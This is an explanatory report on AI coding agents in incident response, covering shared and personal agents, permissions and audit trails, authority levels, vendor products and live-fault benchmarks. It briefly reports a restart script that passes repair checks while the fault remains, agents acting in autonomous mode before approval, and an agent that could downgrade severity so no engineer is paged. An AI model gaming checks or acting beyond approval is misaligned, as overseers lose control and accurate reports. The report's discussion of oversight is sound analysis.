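# AI coding agents in team incident response: shared context, access control and the audit of agent actions

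## What does an AI agent do on an incident team?

A software incident is a period in which a service is failing its users or is about to, and people step in to restore it. Much of that work now happens in a chat channel, and software teams have begun to add AI agents to the channel alongside the engineers. An agent can read monitoring data, search the code, suggest a cause and, in some set-ups, change the running system. Several people may give it instructions in the same conversation.

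### How a team handles an incident

A company with an online service keeps some of its engineers on call. They take turns carrying a device, usually a phone, that alerts ("pages") them at any hour when monitoring detects trouble. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter of the company's handbook on site reliability engineering (the discipline of keeping large services up), gives typical response times of 5 minutes for services that users face directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. The 5-minute limit is so short because a service that must be available 99.99% of the time may be down for only about 13 minutes in a quarter, so in a full outage an engineer who needs 15 minutes to reach a keyboard misses the target. Google estimates that an incident and its follow-up work take six hours on average, so it wants no more than two per 12-hour shift.

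Teams sort faults by severity to decide how much response each one needs. PagerDuty, a firm that sells paging software, publishes a scale called *Severity Levels*. It runs from SEV-1, a critical failure that calls for notifying the public and the executives, down to SEV-5, a cosmetic bug that becomes a ticket. SEV-1 and SEV-2 always count as major incidents and bring a coordinated response. Responders who can't tell which of two levels applies choose the higher one and discuss it afterwards. PagerDuty also lets responders take riskier actions when the incident is more severe. For example, a restart may be the right choice when no customers can pay, even though it would be careless for a slow reporting page.

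In a coordinated response, one responder is the incident commander, who keeps track of the overall picture, assigns tasks and makes decisions. Others run operations, communication and planning. Google's *Managing Incidents* states that only the operations team should modify the system during an incident. In the chapter's made-up example, an engineer named Malcolm deploys a change to processor settings without telling Mary, who is leading the troubleshooting, and the servers crash after restarting with his change. Google calls this "freelancing", though everyone who did it meant well. The chapter also recommends coordinating in chat, partly because the conversation doubles as a log of what happened and when.

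Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* advises responders to mitigate an outage first and ignore the instinct to look for its cause right away. Mitigation is any action that restores service, whether or not it removes the cause, such as diverting traffic from a broken cluster to a healthy one or switching off a subsystem to reduce load. Responders should still save logs and other evidence for the later search for the cause. Recent changes are a good place to start looking, and when a SEV-3 fault is related to a recent deployment, PagerDuty instructs responders to roll back to the earlier version of the software.

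*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated systems for running online services, describes a case in which mitigating an incident can leave its cause in place. A new release of a payment service keeps objects in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills, the program stalls while it tries to free some, payment calls slow down, the checkout page retries them, and the retries add load until the service misses its latency target. The alert is a symptom, and the abandoned orders are the impact. Restarting the program may lower latency for a while, but the fault remains and memory fills again. Rolling back the release removes the fault, though recovery is complete only once latency and the downstream queues return to an acceptable state. The survey defines a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain on which an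 operator could have acted.

Teams write runbooks for faults they have met before, with step-by-step instructions for debugging and mitigating one kind of problem. Crume, Cepoi and colleagues say in *Incident Management Guide* that up-to-date runbooks, which Google calls "playbooks", can speed up a response significantly. Runbooks need updating because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a procedure that resolved one incident can become unsafe after someone changes the architecture. An outdated procedure is as hazardous for software that follows the text literally as it is for a tired engineer.

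When service is back, the team writes a postmortem, which is a review with a timeline, an account of the impact, and a list of things to fix. Crume and colleagues insist that it be blameless, because they assume that everyone involved had good intentions and that blame gets in the way of learning. A blameless timeline must still record accurately who did what, and agents make that harder.

### From writing code to investigating production

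A language model on its own produces text. A coding agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop and gives it tools. At each step, the model specifies a file to read, a command to run or an edit to make, and the program carries this out and returns the result to the model. Anthropic's *Overview* of its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a tool that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and connects to other development tools. When a test fails, the agent reads the error, changes the code and reruns the tests until they pass, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Code*.

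Very little of this loop is specific to programming. An engineer diagnosing a live fault also reads an error, forms a guess, looks something up and tries again, but the inputs are telemetry: metrics (measurements over time), logs (lines of text that programs write as they run) and traces (the path of one request through several services). A coding agent gets telemetry through connectors, configured links to other systems such as a monitoring tool. It can then take an error message from a log, find the line of code that raised it, and find the change that last touched that line.

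Unlike older kinds of automation, such as a fixed pipeline that runs the same analysis on every incident, an agent chooses its next step. According to Zhao and colleagues, it can query traces after it detects latency, inspect a deployment when several services could still be the cause, or stop and hand over to a person when the evidence does not distinguish between the explanations. They count a system as agentic if it has at least two of these properties: an explicit operational goal, hypotheses or other state that persist through the investigation, repeated selection of observations or tools, and a decision to stop, escalate or act based on new evidence.

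Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, gave an example in a 2026 conference talk (*Can Claude Fix Itself?*). On New Year's Eve, internal errors were climbing on one of the company's models, and he opened Claude Code in his own session. The agent already had a file he had written on how a request travels from the edge servers to the machines that run the model, and another file on where the company keeps its data. It wrote a database query and found an unhandled exception in the image-processing code. It found where the code raises that exception, then pulled failing requests and found exactly 22 images in each. Further queries traced the requests to roughly 200 accounts, part of a batch of about 4,000 registered in the same window. The agent then reported that this was fraud and told him to stop looking at the errors. Palcuie says that without the agent he would have filed a bug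 and not contacted the account-abuse team that night. This is one anecdote from an employee of the vendor, and in the same talk he answers "no" to the question of whether Claude can fix incidents by itself. But the steps are typical of such an investigation, and none of them changed anything in production.

### One engineer's agent and the channel's agent

Palcuie was using a personal agent, which one person runs with their own accounts and permissions, so it can access whatever he can. His colleagues see only the parts of the investigation he chooses to paste into the channel, and if the agent breaks something, they know to ask him about it.

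A shared agent works in a team channel, where several people can direct it in the same conversation. One example is Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the chat program Slack. According to its documentation of 3 December 2026, Claude Tag is still in public beta, and each Slack thread is tied to one session, a continuous piece of agent work with its own context. Anyone in the channel can continue the session by replying in the thread. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) uses two terms from video games, "single player" for an agent directed by one person and "multiplayer" for a shared one.

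The two kinds can work side by side. Anthropic's *Claude on call*, which the engineer Sachin Malhotra wrote in September 2026 about his own team, describes a shared agent that responds first when the company's system for building and testing code breaks. The agent has a service account, an account that belongs to software rather than a person, and investigates through the team's monitoring, logs and code. It usually offers a fix as a pull request, a proposed code change that the on-call engineer reviews, merges and deploys. Malhotra built a separate agent in Claude Code for the gradual release of new features, which runs "with my permissions".

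Sharing an agent raises the question of whose instructions it should follow. By default, anyone in a Claude Tag channel can call on the agent, so a request from a colleague who has just joined looks much like one from the incident commander. Incident teams settled this question for people long ago by letting one person decide and one group make changes. A shared agent with write access reopens the question, because someone who would never log in to a production server can now change one by typing a request.

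A personal agent uses its owner's permissions. Anthropic observes that when three engineers and a product manager are debugging in one channel, no single person's access would be the right choice every time. The company therefore gives the agent its own accounts and sets its access separately for each channel, which is one of several possible models.

If an agent acts through a service account, the systems it touches log the service account. The requester, the person whose message or scheduled task led the agent to act, may appear only in the chat thread, or may have logged off hours before a scheduled task ran. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, 2026), Google's paper on agents in its own operations, requires agents to have identities distinct from those of human users, so that each automated action can be traced to a particular agent. A reviewer can then see which agent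 acted, but can't tell from its identity alone who requested the action.

### Five levels of authority

How much these questions matter depends on what the agent may do without asking. Zhao and colleagues define five authority levels by the strongest behaviour a system performs without a new human decision. In the table, the examples for L0, L1, L2 and L4 are research or industrial systems that the survey covers. The L3 example is generic because none of the 22 language-model systems in their audit works at that level.

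| Level | What the system may do | Example | What remains with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Score, classify or rank data it receives | MicroRank, which ranks suspect components from traces | Interpreting the result and acting on it |
| L1, copilot | Retrieve, summarise, explain, recommend | RCACopilot, which suggests a category of root cause from diagnostic data that a fixed procedure collects | Choosing the evidence and carrying out every action |
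| L2, read-only investigator | Choose and run its own queries | RCAgent, which calls diagnostic tools in a workflow at Alibaba Cloud | Approving the conclusions and every change |
| L3, supervised operator | Prepare or execute a limited action that a person has explicitly approved | A runbook executor that stages a rollback and waits | Authorising the step from proposal to action |
| L4, bounded closed loop | Detect, investigate and carry out reversible actions approved in advance | Nissist, which runs the mitigation steps its engine supports and passes the rest to an engineer | Setting the policy and reviewing exceptions |

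The scale measures permission rather than skill. A system with excellent diagnoses but read-only access stays at L2. A crude controller that cannot diagnose causes has more authority if it may carry out even one pre-approved recovery action by itself. An agent also cannot move to a higher level during an incident by gathering more evidence. In the survey's formal model, further observations can reduce the agent's uncertainty, but they do not change which actions it may take without a new human decision, because policy sets those.

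Each higher level requires more controls on the agent. At L2, Zhao and colleagues call for read-only tools, a budget, an audit record and a stopping rule. L3 adds a check of preconditions, a preview of the action, approval and a way to roll back. L4 requires a closed list of permitted actions, a trial on a small part of the system first, checks on the outcome and a kill switch. At L3 someone in the channel reviews the action when it is proposed, while at L4 the deciding human input may be a policy written months earlier by someone who may be unavailable when it takes effect.

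Real agents do not always fit one row. Malhotra's shared agent investigates like an L2 system, but it also writes pull requests, which could count as L3 because that level's definition includes "prepare". Its proposals change nothing in production until a person merges and deploys them, so it is probably fairer to describe the agent as L2 with a drafting function.

Google also uses a scale from L0 to L4 but defines the levels differently from the survey. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Google's L0 as entirely manual work, L2 as a system that acts after a human approves, and L3 as one that acts alone in well-defined scenarios. Google's L2 therefore corresponds roughly to the survey's L3, and Google's L3 to the survey's L4. AI Operator, Google's agent for responding to alerts, works at both L2 and L3 on Google's scale. An engineer must accept its proposals for critical operations, but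 it carries out mitigations by itself in minor incidents.

### The checkout incident

In this invented incident, an online shop deploys release 42 of its checkout service, the software that takes a customer's order and payment, at 14:02. The release includes a database migration, a change to the structure in which the database stores its records. The error rate rises from 0.3% before the release to 6% by 14:10.

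Ana is the incident commander, Ben is the on-call engineer for the checkout service, Chen owns the database, and Dee works in customer support. All four are in the incident channel with a shared agent, and any of them can give it instructions.

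## How do teams use an agent during a live incident?

Malhotra describes how a shared on-call agent works at Anthropic, from the first alert to the weekly handoff. His team runs continuous integration (CI), the system that builds and tests each code change before it ships. A CI failure stops engineers from releasing their work, but customers may not notice, so trying an agent there is less risky than trying one on a shop's checkout. Anthropic sells the agent and is the source of every figure about its performance.

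### From the alert to the first report

Ordinary monitoring rules still raise the alerts. The agent reads each one as it arrives in the team's alert channels and uses the criteria in a file called oncall.md to decide whether to page the on-call engineer or leave the matter until morning. In Malhotra's example, it pages someone if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a known deployment window, and otherwise logs it. When a service is new, the agent also studies the first few days of data and suggests extra alert rules or better thresholds. Team members can also report a problem in the channel, and anyone at the company can open an incident on an internal page, which creates a Slack channel where the agent begins work.

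Malhotra's example rule might page nobody in the checkout incident. The error rate has reached 6%, but it rose straight after a release. If the team had registered 14:00 to 14:30 as a deployment window, the agent would only make its note while customers failed to pay. An exception for deployments makes sense where they cause brief errors that clear up by themselves, but a checkout team would probably want a higher threshold during a deployment instead of no page at all. Anthropic suggests a similar filter in its product documentation (copy of 2 December 2026), where teams list known false alarms in the channel's settings so that the agent skips them. Someone then has to remember to take an alarm off the list when it starts to indicate a real problem.

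Once an alert becomes an incident, an orchestrator agent starts several subagents, each of which investigates one dependency or data source. At Anthropic, the sources include dashboards, the log store, the code repository, the paging system, the channels of other incidents, and Kubernetes, the software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. The orchestrator combines the subagents' findings into a situation report for the incident channel.

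Subagents mainly save time, because they run their queries in parallel. In the checkout incident, one subagent could compare the start of the errors with the deployment history while another read the database logs. Both might report that something changed at 14:02, but the team would still not know whether the new code or the migration caused the errors. Palcuie warns that models still struggle to tell causation from correlation, and adding subagents does not solve that problem.

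Anthropic reports that the agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and that in the fastest cases the agent names the root cause in its first report within 4 minutes. The agent also wrote the first situation report in every recent incident that had one. These figures don't measure how often the first analysis was right. Malhotra acknowledges that it is sometimes wrong, and says that engineers correct the investigation or add their own hypotheses in the thread.

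Whether 14 minutes is fast depends on the service. Malhotra used to expect about an hour of investigating and fixing when a colleague messaged him at night, so having an analysis ready when he opens his laptop saves him effort. But Google's typical response time for a user-facing service is 5 minutes. If the checkout incident opened at 14:10 and the agent took the median time, its analysis would arrive at 14:24. Ben should have been at his keyboard for several minutes by then, and he would check the latest release first. An agent this fast probably helps most when nobody is awake or when no recent change stands out.

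### Instructions that the team can edit

The agent's standing instructions are text files in a GitHub repository, which keeps a history of every change. Several engineers can edit the files, and they can review a new instruction or restore an old one as they would with code. Some of the files are skills, which are instructions the agent loads for a particular kind of task.

One skill is 617 lines long and covers a single class of fault, which the team calls shadow divergence bugs. Malhotra made it during a real incident by working through the fault with the agent step by step, then having the agent write down the procedure from that conversation. The file is in effect a very detailed runbook, and he says it contains every step he takes in a typical investigation. Writing it took little extra work because the investigation had to happen anyway.

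Another file, lessons.md, is a log of resolved incidents. After each one, the agent adds what happened, the cause, the fix and anything surprising. It reads the log at the start of every investigation. When a pattern recurs often enough, the team moves it into the relevant skill. One entry records a mistake by Malhotra himself, who drew a conclusion from a configuration file before he looked at the metrics. The log now includes an instruction for the agent to query the data first.

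A customer of Anthropic keeps its procedures in much the same way, with a skill in the team's repository next to the runbooks and the notes on each alert. According to the company, a couple of senior engineers previously kept that knowledge in their heads. Because the agent adds to its log automatically, an entry with the wrong cause can lead the next investigation to the same mistake, so people need to review the log as much as the skills.

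### Fixes, checks and the handoff

The agent usually finds the cause and checks the result, while a person makes the change, as in Malhotra's opening example. At 10pm a colleague told him that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. The agent found that they had disappeared that morning, when someone turned on a feature flag (a switch that enables code without a new release), and judged that turning the flag off again would be safe. Malhotra asked his colleague to do so, and three minutes later the agent reported that the rules skipping the tests were gone and the error rate was back to normal.

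Most of the agent's own fixes are pull requests. It also advises engineers on when to take machines out of service in the Kubernetes cluster and how to add capacity when demand surges. At Anthropic, every pull request, including the agent's, has a named human owner, and nobody can merge it without approval.

Malhotra's personal agent, which runs with his own permissions, handles gradual releases. It sends a small share of live traffic to the new code, watches for problems, and raises or lowers the share without asking each time. Because this agent is separate, the one that everyone in the channel can direct doesn't need permission to change the release flags.

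The shared agent checks a fix with many of the same connectors it used to investigate the incident. If those connectors cannot detect a fault, the agent will miss it both times. In the checkout incident, an error rate back at 0.3% would not show whether the orders saved since 14:02 are intact.

The agent then writes a postmortem for its log and for the handoff to the next engineer. It produces a handoff report every Monday, with daily summaries in between. Another agent, ci-weather, gathers information from all the incident channels and from build and deployment data, and posts a bulletin that anyone in the company can read. Engineers now check the bulletin to see whether to hold back their changes, instead of messaging the on-call team. Malhotra says the team had to rework the bulletin's format several times before people found it readable.

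Anthropic has also published a starter kit that turns a team's past incidents into troubleshooting guides and sets up an agent in the team's incident channel. The agent is read-only. It can diagnose a fault and alert people, but a team that wants it to open pull requests or change flags automatically has to add those abilities.

### How other agents divide the work

Some products mainly help people coordinate. The incident management company Rootly has an agent that pages people, changes an incident's severity, drafts messages to customers and lists what is still open. In the checkout incident, Ana could use it to raise the severity while Dee asked it to draft a message to customers who couldn't pay. According to the November 2026 documentation, the agent acts with the Rootly permissions of whoever asks, and it replies in a thread so that everyone in the channel can see what it does. It can't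 page responders or change an incident from a private message. This restriction is useful during an incident because a severity change that the commander hasn't seen can misdirect responders.

Record-keeping is another coordination task. Arnaud Lagarde, a PagerDuty executive, told ITPro in *‘This is a massive change’* that the first agent a customer should install is Scribe, which documents the response, because people record very little when they have to do it by hand. He was promoting his own company's products, but Malhotra's log also depends on record-keeping, because an agent can only reuse what a person or a tool wrote down during an earlier incident.

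Datadog, which makes monitoring software, runs the agent's investigation in the incident channel. Its *Incident AI* (November 2026 copy) says that a responder starts the agent with a short message, and can add a hint such as the time of a deployment or a suspected component. The agent reads the incident's timeline and telemetry, posts its progress in a thread, and puts only the final summary and recommended next steps in the main channel. A hint would narrow the search, but it might also make the agent less likely to look elsewhere.

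The agent can also use material that people have already shared. In *Accelerate investigations with AI in Datadog Incident Response*, Maher, Rodman and Sandu give the examples of a latency graph posted in the channel and a summary of a conference call. Datadog's software summarises such calls about every 10 minutes. It also offers anyone who joins late a private summary of the incident, so the people already working don't have to stop and explain.

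PagerDuty starts its agent, Paige, sooner. A team can add Paige to an escalation policy, the list that determines whom the system pages and in what order. PagerDuty's *Trigger Paige via Escalation Policy* states that the agent works "in parallel with your human responders" and does not replace them or delay a page. In October 2026 this feature was still in early access. Paige reads only the first 2,000 characters of an incident note, according to PagerDuty's *Paige (SRE Agent)*, so a responder who pastes in a long log should put the important lines at the top.

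Before Amazon Web Services (AWS) DevOps Agent investigates a new incident, it checks whether the incident is related to an active investigation. According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, as of May 2026, the agent compares the incident's components, region and timing with those of active investigations from a recent period, typically 20 minutes. If the incident seems related to one of them, the agent passes its details to that investigation, and an engineer can separate the two if the match is wrong. Without this check, a failing checkout, a slow database and a growing queue of payments could lead to three investigations of one fault. The agent then looks for a root cause and offers to write a mitigation plan.

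Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can also carry out the fix. *Execute mitigations* gives an illustrative case in which a service's memory use reaches 94% at 3:47 a.m. The agent acknowledges the alert, finds no recent deployment, recalls that a restart solved a similar problem before, and asks for approval to restart the service. After the restart, memory use falls to 42% and the agent marks the incident resolved.

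Acknowledging an alert normally stops the paging system from trying the next person, so an agent that acknowledges and then waits for approval needs some other way to make sure somebody is awake. The earlier restart in this example is weak evidence that restarting fixes the problem, because it came back, as it would in the payment service that Zhao and colleagues describe.

A setting determines whether the agent waits for approval. Microsoft's *Run modes* explains that in review mode the agent asks before it changes Azure resources, while in autonomous mode it acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents. But the June 2026 copy is inconsistent about the default, which is review in the text but autonomous in a table entry for incident response plans. In March, that table still listed review. A team would have to check its own configuration to know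 which mode applies.

Other vendors want the agent to take the page first and involve an engineer only if it can't deal with the problem. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, launched Devin Oncall in October 2026. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that at one customer, Reducto, it handles most engineering alerts first. It often fixes medium-severity problems itself, or writes and tests a pull request before it pages anyone. A second agent reviews the investigation for errors such as dismissing contrary data or treating a recent deployment as proof of the cause.

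Resolve AI, a start-up that specialises in running production systems, announced a similar product in November. Business News This Week's *ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model*, which reads as a company press release, says the agent "takes the page, closes what it can" and escalates the rest with its investigation attached. Resolve AI's *Your on-call engineers start every shift with answers, not alerts* adds that customers decide which actions need approval and that engineers make the final call on high-severity issues. But the agent also assesses severity. If it rated the checkout incident as minor because 94% of requests still succeeded, Ben might not be paged and so might not get to make that call. An agent that takes the first page therefore has to be good at judging severity as well as finding causes.

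NeuBird, another vendor, goes further. Its December product, described in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026), puts an agent in the incident commander's role and brings in people when the agent needs their judgement. A NeuBird executive said it could build and roll out a security patch within seconds or even milliseconds, subject to the customer's approvals. Nobody can review a patch in that time, so those approvals would have to be rules that someone wrote in advance. The outlet that published the interview was a paid media partner of the conference where it took place.

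| Agent | What starts its work | What people receive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CI agent | An alert, a message or a new incident channel | A situation report, often followed by a pull request |
| Rootly's agent | A message from a responder | A completed request, such as a page or a draft |
| Datadog's investigator | A button, command or message | A root-cause summary and next steps |
| PagerDuty's Paige | A new incident, if the team has enabled this | Likely causes and sometimes a recommended workflow |
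| AWS DevOps Agent | A ticket, an alarm or a manual request | A root cause and an offer of a mitigation plan |
| Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent | An alert or a request | A proposed action, or a report of one already taken |
| Devin Oncall | An alert or bug report | A tested pull request, or no page if the agent fixed the fault |
| Resolve AI's agent | An alert | A page with findings attached, if the agent escalates |

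### What customers report

Most published results come from customers that a vendor chose to present. Datadog's *Delightroom automates incident response and scales global operations* says one small company cut the time for detection and root-cause analysis from about 20 minutes to about 5 for many incidents. Rachleff and colleagues report that Devin handled half the incidents at the investment platform AngelList from start to finish and identified root causes 3.5 times as often as the company's own tool. VentureBeat's *Resolve AI says the AI coding boom is breaking production systems* repeats the vendor's claim that the delivery company DoorDash reduced its time to root cause by "up to 87 percent", a best-case figure.

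In a more modest example from Anthropic, a customer's platform team let Claude Tag read its alert channels, tickets, build history and code for two weeks. In five cases, the agent traced the first report to the underlying cause and the relevant code. Five cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, but a read-only trial like this lets a team find out with little effort whether the agent can handle the team's systems.

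Krafton, the South Korean publisher of the video game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, reports larger changes. TechTarget's *Datadog shops* covers a June 2026 talk by Junghun Kim, a Krafton engineer. The company's mean time to repair fell from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, and its mean time to detect an incident from 8.8 minutes to 1.6. It had 107 incidents in 2024 and 24 so far in 2026. Kim credited the response platform his team had built, "not some sort of AI magic".

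The rest of Krafton's story supports him, because it describes changes that can shorten repairs without a language model. According to a customer report by Datadog, engineers used to create a chat channel for each incident by hand and invite people one at a time, and separate teams sometimes worked on the same fault without coordinating. Now the software creates the channel and invites the right people as soon as an engineer declares an incident. Prepared workflows, some of them automatic, restart services, add servers or switch to a backup. Datadog's *From Alerts to Autonomy*, the summary of Kim's talk, mentions a safeguard that stops the system from removing servers during an incident.

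Krafton's AI coding agents help engineers debug across several data sources, and they draft postmortems, runbooks and handoff notes. The customer report focuses mostly on the postmortem drafts, which can't have shortened the repair because engineers need them only afterwards. Kim told his audience that AI still makes wrong judgements during incidents, and that critical actions that are hard to reverse are too risky to leave to it.

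The Krafton numbers are an imperfect measure even of the platform. The 2026 count covers a little over five months, and at that pace the year would end with about 54 incidents, which is half the 2024 total rather than less than a quarter of it. Datadog says that before the overhaul Krafton tracked detection and repair by hand and had no reliable way to measure either. If the 2024 averages come from that period, they are uncertain. The customer report gives a detection time of 3.89 minutes, while Kim gave 1.6, so the figures presumably cover different periods or use different definitions.

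Getswish, which runs the Swedish payment app Swish, improved its incident response before it adopted agents. TechTarget reports that in 2021 the press learned of an outage before the company's IT provider did. Getswish then rebuilt its release process and its incident practices along the lines of Google's handbook, and by late 2024 its own reliability team could detect and resolve a high-profile incident within five hours. In June 2026 it was still deciding which of Datadog's new agent features to evaluate. If it had bought an agent in 2022, the vendor might now be crediting the agent with the same improvement.

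The before-and-after figures here cannot show how much an agent contributed, because nobody knows how long the same incidents would have taken without it. Companies often introduce an agent while also improving their monitoring and runbooks. They may also introduce it after an unusually bad year, when the next year would probably have been better anyway. With only a few dozen incidents, one long outage can change the average substantially. The average also changes if software records the start or end of an incident at a different moment than people did.

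Repair times also don't show separately how many minutes responders lose to a confident but wrong diagnosis, or whether engineers could still find the fault if the agent were unavailable. Eric Swanson, a reliability engineer who spoke to TechTarget on his own behalf, worries that such tools will weaken the skills people build by thinking problems through.

A team could get a better answer by withholding the agent's report in a random share of minor incidents and comparing repair times. It would also need to record wrong diagnoses, since a fast first report helps little if it leads Ben to the wrong service.

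## How well do agents diagnose and repair incidents?

A benchmark avoids the uncertainty of before-and-after figures from real incidents. Researchers break a test system on purpose, so they know the right answer before the agent starts, and they can repeat the fault with a different agent.

### How a live-fault benchmark works

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 90 problems. Each problem runs on a working Kubernetes cluster with a demonstration application, such as a social network or a hotel booking site, and simulated users who send it traffic. The benchmark then injects a fault. In one problem, it sets the wrong network port for the service that handles user accounts, and users' requests begin to fail.

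The agent can query metrics, search logs, inspect traces and run commands that change the cluster. It first submits a written diagnosis, then tries to repair the system and signals when it has finished. It gets no feedback on the diagnosis before the repair, so it may start with a wrong idea of the cause. The whole attempt is limited to 30 minutes.

A second language model compares the agent's diagnosis with the known cause and answers nine yes-or-no questions about the diagnosis. The questions fall into three groups, which cover whether the agent found the component where the fault began, got details such as the port number right, and judged the extent of the damage correctly. The score is the average share of "yes" answers across the three groups, and the pass mark is 7/9. An agent that gets one whole group wrong fails, because it can score at most 6/9.

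The judging model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with a human expert's verdict on 95 of 100 diagnoses. It also powers two of the tested agents, which might bias its verdicts in their favour, but judges built on two other companies' models agreed with it 88% and 91% of the time.

An ordinary program scores the repair by checking whether the fault is gone and whether the system is healthy again, for example whether users' requests succeed. A weaker check is easy to fool. On ITBench, an older benchmark, a script that repeatedly restarts programs can pass 8 of the 18 repair problems, because restarting clears the alert even though the fault remains.

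### Results on test systems

Clark and colleagues ran two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and Stratus, a research agent that several of them had helped build to repair cloud systems. Each agent attempted every problem three times under two conditions. The figures in brackets come from runs with unrelated disturbances, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in one run |
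|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% (62.6%) | 75.6% (76.3%) | 60.7% (53.7%) |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% (51.5%) | 78.5% (61.1%) | 54.8% (39.6%) |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% (59.3%) | 63.7% (61.9%) | 53.3% (45.9%) |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% (38.1%) | 40.4% (41.9%) | 27.4% (26.7%) |

The disturbances made every agent's diagnoses worse. In the runs, all the agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the fault they were looking for. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real fault but discarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was investigating.

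The kind of fault made an even bigger difference. Of the 90 problems, 34 come from older benchmarks, 43 resemble those, and 13 involve new kinds of failure. Without disturbances, Claude Code's combined score was 60.8% on the older problems and 28.2% on the new ones, while Codex's was 57.8% and 15.4%. In one new problem, which simulates a damaged disk, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run, and neither proposed examining the disk.

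In another new kind of failure, a brief shortage of processor time makes requests time out, the software retries each one up to 30 times, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the shortage has ended. No agent identified both conditions that together cause this. The rates for the new problems are rough because 13 problems with three attempts each give only 39 runs per condition. Claude Code even did better on the new problems with disturbances (48.7%) than without.

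In a simpler kind of test, an agent receives recorded telemetry from a past fault and only has to identify the cause. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used two such benchmarks to compare general coding agents with agents designed to find root causes. Averaged over four models, the general agents' top answer was right 36.1% of the time, against 17.9% and 5.6% for the two specialised designs. The best combination of agent and model, Codex with GPT-5.5, reached 51.2%.

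One of the failures shows that the general agents lacked knowledge of how the system normally behaves. Asked about a latency spike at around 02:15, the agent blamed a count of network errors on one machine because that number had jumped the most. That count is always erratic under load, so an engineer who knew the system would have recognised the jump as noise. The real cause was an overloaded processor in one container, where usage had risen from almost nothing by an amount that looked modest next to the error count.

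Huang and colleagues then added software that extracts lessons from earlier diagnoses of the same system, tests them and supplies them to the agent. With it, average accuracy rose from 36.1% to 59.0%. They were evaluating their own software, but the result gives some support to keeping files like Malhotra's lessons.md.

An agent's score also depends on the evidence it can read. Zhao and colleagues point out that on ORCA-bench, another interactive benchmark, every metric changes when the evidence includes source code. A team that connects an agent to its monitoring but not its code therefore shouldn't expect to match the results of a test that included both.

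Most of these tests also start each fault in a fresh system, whereas production faults can overlap. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) presents a benchmark in which an agent maintains a running application while new faults keep arriving. Researchers can replay the same sequence of faults for each agent to compare them fairly. A careless repair could presumably still cause trouble when the next fault arrives, which a test of separate faults would miss.

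### Why one vendor reports 100% and another 38.8%

Agents have improved a great deal on SREGym since Clark and colleagues ran their tests. In October 2026, Cognition claimed that Devin Oncall had "saturated" the benchmark by diagnosing and repairing every fault. The score comes from SREGym-Lite, a curated set of 17 faults, and not from the full 90. Rachleff and colleagues give these results for it:

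| Model | Agent | Correct diagnosis and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | CloudThinker | 76.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Devin Oncall | 85.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Devin Oncall | 94.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Devin Oncall | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Devin Oncall | 100% |

Cognition measured the Devin Oncall scores itself and took the others from the benchmark's public leaderboard. CloudThinker, a rival agent, also scored 100% on that leaderboard with GPT-6 Astra, so a perfect score doesn't seem to depend on anything specific to Devin.

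Seventeen faults are too few to show that an agent hardly ever fails. An agent with a true success rate of 84% that attempted each fault once would still succeed on all 17 about one time in twenty (0.84^17 ≈ 0.05). The faults were also selected, so even a true success rate of 100% would apply only to faults like these.

Resolve AI published a much lower number in November. According to its press release, carried by Business News This Week, the company trained a model called SRE-1 to find the causes of production alerts and tested it five times on each of 49 difficult production cases. Single investigations passed 38.8% of the time, up from 6.9% before training. When the company combined five investigations of the same case, SRE-1 matched the strongest general model the company had tested, at a lower cost.

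Both claims can be true because the companies measured different things. Cognition tested a complete agent, with some of the strongest models available, on faults that researchers had injected into demonstration applications. Resolve AI tested a fairly small model on incidents chosen for their difficulty, in real companies' systems, where the relevant evidence may be missing or spread over many tools. SRE-1 was also scored on finding the cause, while an agent on SREGym has to repair the system, which is not necessarily harder because the agent can try a fix, see whether the errors stop and try again.

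Each company also benefits from the kind of number it published. Cognition sells an agent that can run on any company's model, so it benefits when that agent tops a well-known benchmark. Resolve AI sells a model trained specifically for production, and a test on which models without that training do badly makes the training look worthwhile. The same press release says customers report "up to 95%" accuracy in finding root causes. One company can publish both 38.8% and 95% for its technology, depending on which cases it counts and whether it tests the model alone or the whole product.

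Resolve AI separately tested its complete system on 178 production alerts with verified causes. The system solved about twice as many as general coding agents did, but the release gives no solve rate for either. If the coding agents solved 20%, for example, Resolve AI's system would have solved about 40% and left more than half the alerts unsolved.

Rachleff and colleagues warn against reading too much into the benchmark. They write that in production, agents still stop at the first plausible cause and an engineer has to tell them to investigate further. In the checkout incident, such an agent might stop after identifying release 42 as the cause, but Ana couldn't choose a repair until she knew which part of the release was at fault.

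### Reading logs and judging causes

Palcuie saw the same weakness in his own work at Anthropic. His talk divides incident response into four steps, observe, orient, decide and act, a scheme from fighter pilot training. He calls language models superhuman at the first step, because they can query many sources at once with almost no mistakes and read thousands of log lines without getting bored. In one incident, servers were crashing and he was reading the logs by hand. A teammate who had not yet trained for on-call work gave the same logs to Claude Code, which found the file, the line and the failed check before Palcuie had finished two pages.

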